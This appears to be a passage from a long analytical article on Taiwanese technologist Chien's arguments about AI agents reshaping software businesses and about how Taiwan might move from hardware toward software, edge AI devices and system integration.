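Keeping the data may not be enough, though. On the day of its results, Salesforce launched a plugin that lets ChatGPT and Dots work with its customer records. A salesperson can now update her list of likely deals by talking to ChatGPT. Salesforce still holds the records and controls access to them, but she has less and less reason to open its program, and she deals with OpenAI all day instead. In Chicago Booth Review's *Will Salesforce and Adobe Survive the SaaS Apocalypse?* (2026), Marc Knez of the University of Chicago describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent uses each of his subscribed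 apps for him. Wilkinson adds that agents can work directly with databases and move the data out, which would make it much easier for customers to leave. If he is right, an established firm's advantage will last only a few years.

### The law firm as a software company

In his June 2026 talk, Chien also applied the first half of his comparison to the professions. He said that a law firm that trains its own legal model becomes a software company too, and the lawyers who remain become managers. Such a firm does have old case files and its partners' tacit knowledge, which software companies lack. But if it uses the model only for its own clients and bills them as before, it is still a law firm with better tools. It becomes a software company when it charges others to use the model, though rival firms may hesitate to send their clients' secrets to a competitor.

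They can buy from a neutral supplier instead. Harvey, which sells AI for legal research and drafting, raised $550 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to 商傳媒's *AI代理程式革新軟體互動模式 投資者蜂擁押注「AI原生操作系統」* (2026). Model makers are also moving into the professions. Chien pointed out that in May Anthropic had expanded the agents it offers financial firms for due diligence and company valuation. A law firm that wants to sell software will have to compete with both neutral suppliers and model makers.

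## What did he think Taiwanese companies should build?

On one slide, Chien (簡) calls Taiwan's part in artificial intelligence "invisible AI". Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe sees an American company's name, but not where the chips and servers behind the answer came from. On the same slide, he quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying "Amazing Hardware, Software is Terrible!" at Stanford University in August 2024.

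In October 2023 Chien (簡) had described much the same position more cheerfully, saying that the whole world was mining and Taiwan could sell the shovels. A shovel seller gets paid whether or not the miner finds gold. By June 2026, 傅 reports, Chien had added a warning that the shovels must be efficient and cheap, because miners who can't make a living stop buying them.

Being invisible may not cost Taiwan much money. In an interview published by Taiwan FactCheck Center, the investor 林家振 argued that software is worth ten times as much as hardware in AI, because people buy a computer once but pay for its software every month. He invests only in software, so his view is unsurprising. But according to one of Chien's slides, TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has a market value greater than Taiwan's GDP. That comparison makes TSMC look bigger than it is, because market value reflects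 many years of expected profits and GDP measures one year's output, but the company is still benefiting from the AI boom. Firms that assemble servers from other companies' parts earn much thinner margins, so they have more reason to look for something else to sell.

### Three advantages and three challenges

In his 2025 material, Chien says Taiwan has three advantages. American AI companies need its chips, servers and edge devices, which run AI locally instead of sending everything to a data centre. American manufacturers want supply chains that exclude China, especially for drones and robots. Taiwan's population is also ageing, and the resulting shortage of workers will create business in what he calls a "golden decade".

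The first two depend on decisions in Washington. If a future American government worries less about Chinese drones, Taiwanese makers will have to compete with Chinese makers on price again. Ageing is more dependable, because nearly everyone who will start work in 2040 has already been born.

He puts the three challenges as questions. The first is whether Taiwan can manage without its own AI software. He says models still need a lot of work in traditional Chinese, with large gaps in law, government, education and culture. A worker in Taichung who asks about severance pay, for example, might get an answer in perfect Chinese that is based on mainland Chinese law. The second question is whether Taiwan can manage without using AI, given that its competitors might overtake it. The third is what Taiwan can do about its shortage of software people, when each new generation is smaller and divides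 more sharply into the highly skilled and the rest.

By 2026 he thought the labour shortage was also slowing AI adoption. In a column of 5 June, Chien (簡) wrote that Taiwanese companies have such trouble finding staff that they don't dismiss anyone, so employees feel no pressure to learn AI. He compared Taiwan to a frog in slowly heating water. He added that Taiwanese employers felt less urgency than those in America or China.

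That is odd if the shortage is such a good reason to automate, because a hotel owner who can't find a night clerk should be eager to do it. Chien's explanation is that many owners of small firms are old, and that a business with a limited local market gains little from working faster, since everyone just goes home earlier. This may partly explain why so few companies in INSIDE's 2025 survey used agents.

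Large manufacturers that sell worldwide have more to gain, and he found them keener. Formosa Plastics uses AI to monitor its pipes. The telephone company Chunghwa Telecom has 8,000 kinds of forms. Its auditors used to check only a sample, but now the company scans them all and has AI look for contradictions. But Chien wanted companies in every trade to do more with AI than save money. He hoped, for example, that chemical firms would use it to find formulas for new products.

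### Keeping the brain in Taiwan

Chien explained in the spring of 2025 how Taiwan might move from hardware to software. TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and nobody knew how high American tariffs would go. If they ended up high for both Taiwan and South-East Asia, he said, Taiwanese companies would have to build factories in America. He saw no harm in that, since it would relieve Taiwan's shortages of energy and workers, and the country could use the chance to move gradually from manufacturing into software services, as 紀 and 張 report.

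His model was TSMC's factory in Nanjing, in mainland China. During the pandemic the company couldn't send engineers there, so it managed the plant remotely, and Chien said production improved. Mark Liu (劉德音), TSMC's chairman at the time, called this keeping the brain in Taiwan. Chien concluded that TSMC only had to keep the software that controls the plant.

The example shows that skilled work can stay when the machines are somewhere else, but not that a manufacturer can become a software company. TSMC earns its money by making chips, and its control software is valuable because of what its engineers know about making them. A maker of phone chargers that opened a plant in Texas and supervised it from Taoyuan would have moved its factory and kept a few engineers. To earn money from software services, it would have to sell its control system to other factories, including competitors. It would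 also need programmers, whom Taiwan lacks, while the people it no longer needed in Taoyuan would be assembly workers.

Many companies can't afford the first step. Chien pointed this out in the same interview, to reassure people who feared that TSMC and its suppliers would leave. He said that most suppliers for servers with Nvidia's B200 chip are in Taiwan, and that not all of them earn enough to produce in America. This is a problem for his plan, because the firms with the thinnest margins would have to pay the tariff and would have little left to spend on a new line of business.

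Managing plants abroad may also be harder than the Nanjing case suggests, since engineers on both sides there spoke the same language. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's early 2024 interview *「護國神山」台積電出海的下一步,如何培育科技人才?*, 楊光磊, a former research director at TSMC, was pessimistic about the company's overseas expansion. He said going abroad had always been a weakness of Taiwan's because its culture doesn't suit running operations overseas.

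Chien also expected TSMC's fame to help Taiwanese companies buy foreign ones, as Nokia once raised Finland's profile. Buying a software company is faster than training a generation of programmers. According to the headline of a *Business Next* article from the first half of 2026, he urged Taiwan to "reasonably occupy" other countries' resources and brains. He warns there that without change Taiwan will be so poor that it has nothing left but money. Nokia is an uncomfortable comparison because Finland suffered badly when the company's phone business collapsed.

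### AI inside devices

Chien's slide on edge AI lists smart cars, drones, industrial robots and medical instruments. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly six metres in the fifth of a second it waits for a data centre to respond, so it has to recognise a child in the road by itself. A drone may lose its signal, and a hospital may not want to send patients' data elsewhere. An agent in a data centre can still plan a delivery robot's route for the day, as long as a chip in the robot controls the brakes.

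Taiwan's many specialised manufacturers have a good chance in this market because the products vary so much. A surgical instrument and a farm drone need different sensors, batteries and safety approvals. Advantech published his 2025 Computex conversation and sells hardware for this market, so it had something to gain from publicising his views.

He returned to medical devices in his June 2026 column. One system he described helps brain surgeons identify the right area during an operation. Another monitors the breathing of patients in deep comas, which staff used to check with a stethoscope. Chien argued that software on its own has a really hard time getting out of Taiwan, but that it can be sold abroad as part of a device. Hospitals already know how to buy instruments, and a hospital that has put a monitor beside every bed is unlikely to replace them all because a rival's software is slightly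 cheaper.

Edge devices could still leave Taiwan as invisible as before. *簡立峰：硬體是台灣最大護城河！* (2026), an article in 數位時代 (*Business Next*), takes its title from Chien's claim that hardware is Taiwan's biggest moat. One of its examples is Minimis, an Australian start-up that visited Taiwan five times in a year to find a manufacturer for its augmented-reality glasses. That persistence reflects well on Taiwan's factories, but a Taiwanese partner would again be making another company's hardware. The article's other example, 思沃科技, is closer to what Chien has in mind, since it uses AI to develop custom robots faster.

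### His advice to start-ups in 2026

On 24 June 2026 Chien advised software start-ups to solve the hardware industry's problems, and to use its strengths to grow and go abroad with it. According to an earlier *Business Next* headline, he told them to avoid the small markets of food, clothing, housing and transport and work on problems the size of TSMC's.

A start-up might, for example, write software to spot bad solder joints on circuit boards. A manufacturer in Taoyuan could let it use a million photographs of good and faulty boards, and pay for the result. If the manufacturer then opened a plant in Mexico, it would take the software along, and the factory next door might soon buy it too, giving the start-up foreign customers without its having opened a sales office.

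This approach could also go wrong if the manufacturer forbids the start-up to sell to competitors, or if every factory wants its own version, leaving the start-up to do custom work for a few powerful clients. Founders who follow Chien's advice need to settle early who owns the photographs and what the start-up may do with the software trained on them.

On 19 November 2026, at the start-up fair Meet Taipei, Chien (簡) gave a reason for working with established companies. Competitors can all get similar AI tools and copy an idea within a day, so he put the barrier to entry at 80% industry knowledge and 20% AI skill. Mature companies have the real business settings and years of data that start-ups lack, as well as offices and customers abroad. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but knowing which problem a factory will pay to solve is more valuable when code is easy to produce. He was especially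 hopeful about "agentic R&D", in which agents help to screen drugs, develop materials, and design chips and buildings.

In the same talk he strongly advised against one-person start-ups in Taiwan unless the founder plans for countries such as America or Japan from the first day, because the Taiwanese market is too small for them to grow quickly. 數位時代's *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026), the summary of a podcast with him, adds that hardware needs a team and that pure software lacks supporting services in Taiwan. In Silicon Valley, which suits solo founders best, 19 of the 100 start-ups that the investor Y Combinator selected this year have a single founder working with agents, and the other 81 have more than one person.

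His June column had called for more one-person companies to handle customs declarations or tax returns for small firms that don't know how to use AI. The two positions are consistent if the June companies are meant only to earn one person a living, while the November ones are meant to grow. But in the same June column, he describes the owners of those small firms as mostly too old to change.

Many founders seem to be going abroad on their own. According to the headline of 數位時代's *創業新聲帶247.2026 創業大調查* (2026), a podcast about a survey of start-ups, going straight to Silicon Valley has become normal. These founders meet Chien's condition that companies think about foreign markets from day one. But if they stay there, Taiwan loses their brainpower as well as the manufacturing.

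### Software firms without hardware

A few Taiwanese companies have done well with software alone. In *軟體大未來*, 王, 陳 and 廖 (2024) profile several, including Appier, which they call Taiwan's first AI unicorn (a start-up worth more than $1 billion), Perfect Corp, which makes a beauty app, and 91APP, which supplies online shops with software. Gogolook, known for an app that identifies unknown callers, was the first software company on the Taiwan stock exchange's Innovation Board. The book also covers iKala.

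None of these companies had to sell its software inside another company's hardware, and Chien sits on the boards of two of them. Their success is consistent with his claim that pure software is hard, since he didn't say it was impossible, and a book of success stories leaves out the firms that failed. Appier's listing in Japan fits his advice to look beyond Taiwan. But his advice is less useful to a founder with a product like Gogolook's, who would gain little from partnering with a circuit board maker.

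### Manufacturers as system integrators

Chien told a Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forum on 21 July 2026 that certain Taiwanese companies had moved from pure manufacturing into system integration, which could bring them higher margins and more service work, according to 科技新報's *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大！* (2026). A system integrator combines hardware and software from many suppliers into a working system. For an AI company, that could be a room full of servers with power, cooling and networking, ready to switch on. According to the article's headline, three Taiwanese companies besides TSMC are among the 150 most valuable in the world.

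Integration doesn't always raise margins. Suppose a manufacturer sells server cases for $1,000 that cost it $900, a margin of 10%. It then starts selling complete racks for $3 million that cost it $2.8 million, mostly for chips. It makes $200,000 on each rack, but its margin falls below 7% because most of the price goes to the chip supplier. The margin rises if customers also pay for design, installation and years of maintenance, and software and agents that watch for faults could be worth their cost in that work. A high share price isn't enough to tell which of these a company is doing, because investors have been paying more for shares in almost any company that supplies AI data centres.

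### Who will write the software?

The strongest argument against Chien's route is that Taiwan's software is weak partly because its hardware is so strong. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says that very high salaries in hardware and semiconductors have drawn a vast number of software people into serving that industry instead of consumers. Learning to write software for hardware was also of little use for writing apps. Tang adds that hardware companies absorb the risk, whereas a software start-up can lose its whole market to a newcomer. 林家振 says the chip designer MediaTek and the games industry hire the few software people Taiwan has, while AI firms are small and pay less.

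Chien's advice implies a reply, which is that if hardware companies have the money, start-ups should sell to them. Chip companies would then buy software from start-ups with the profits they now spend on programmers' salaries. But this would give Taiwan still more factory software, and by Tang's account, writing it was poor preparation for writing the kind Schmidt was presumably complaining about. AI may have made it easier to switch to that kind, since agents now write much of the code and programmers can spend their time learning what customers want.

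Chien still regarded people as the main obstacle in October 2026. Chien (簡) wrote in a column that Taiwanese companies use AI fairly well but can't yet design with it. He compared them to someone who is good at installing an air conditioner, a skill that doesn't produce anything to sell. His remedy is mostly education, with more projects, more curiosity and fewer standard answers. That would take many years to reach the labour market, and in June he had given companies five years to seize the opportunity. In *乘著台積電的風出海！* (傅, 2026), 程世嘉 of iKala says Taiwanese manufacturers most need people in marketing, public relations and lobbying, rather than in engineering. Companies can hire such people abroad now, and Chien already wants Taiwan to take in more foreign workers.

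Capital may be easier to redirect than talent. Chien noted in June 2026 that many Taiwanese companies have plenty of cash after the stock market rose. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台灣晶圓代工優勢獨步全球,下一步怎麼走?*, the journalist 林宏文 proposes that companies fund young people's start-ups, and that TSMC put spare resources into software once its lead in hardware is safe. A manufacturer that invests in its software suppliers would share the risk that now keeps programmers in salaried jobs, but it would probably want a say in whom those suppliers sell to.
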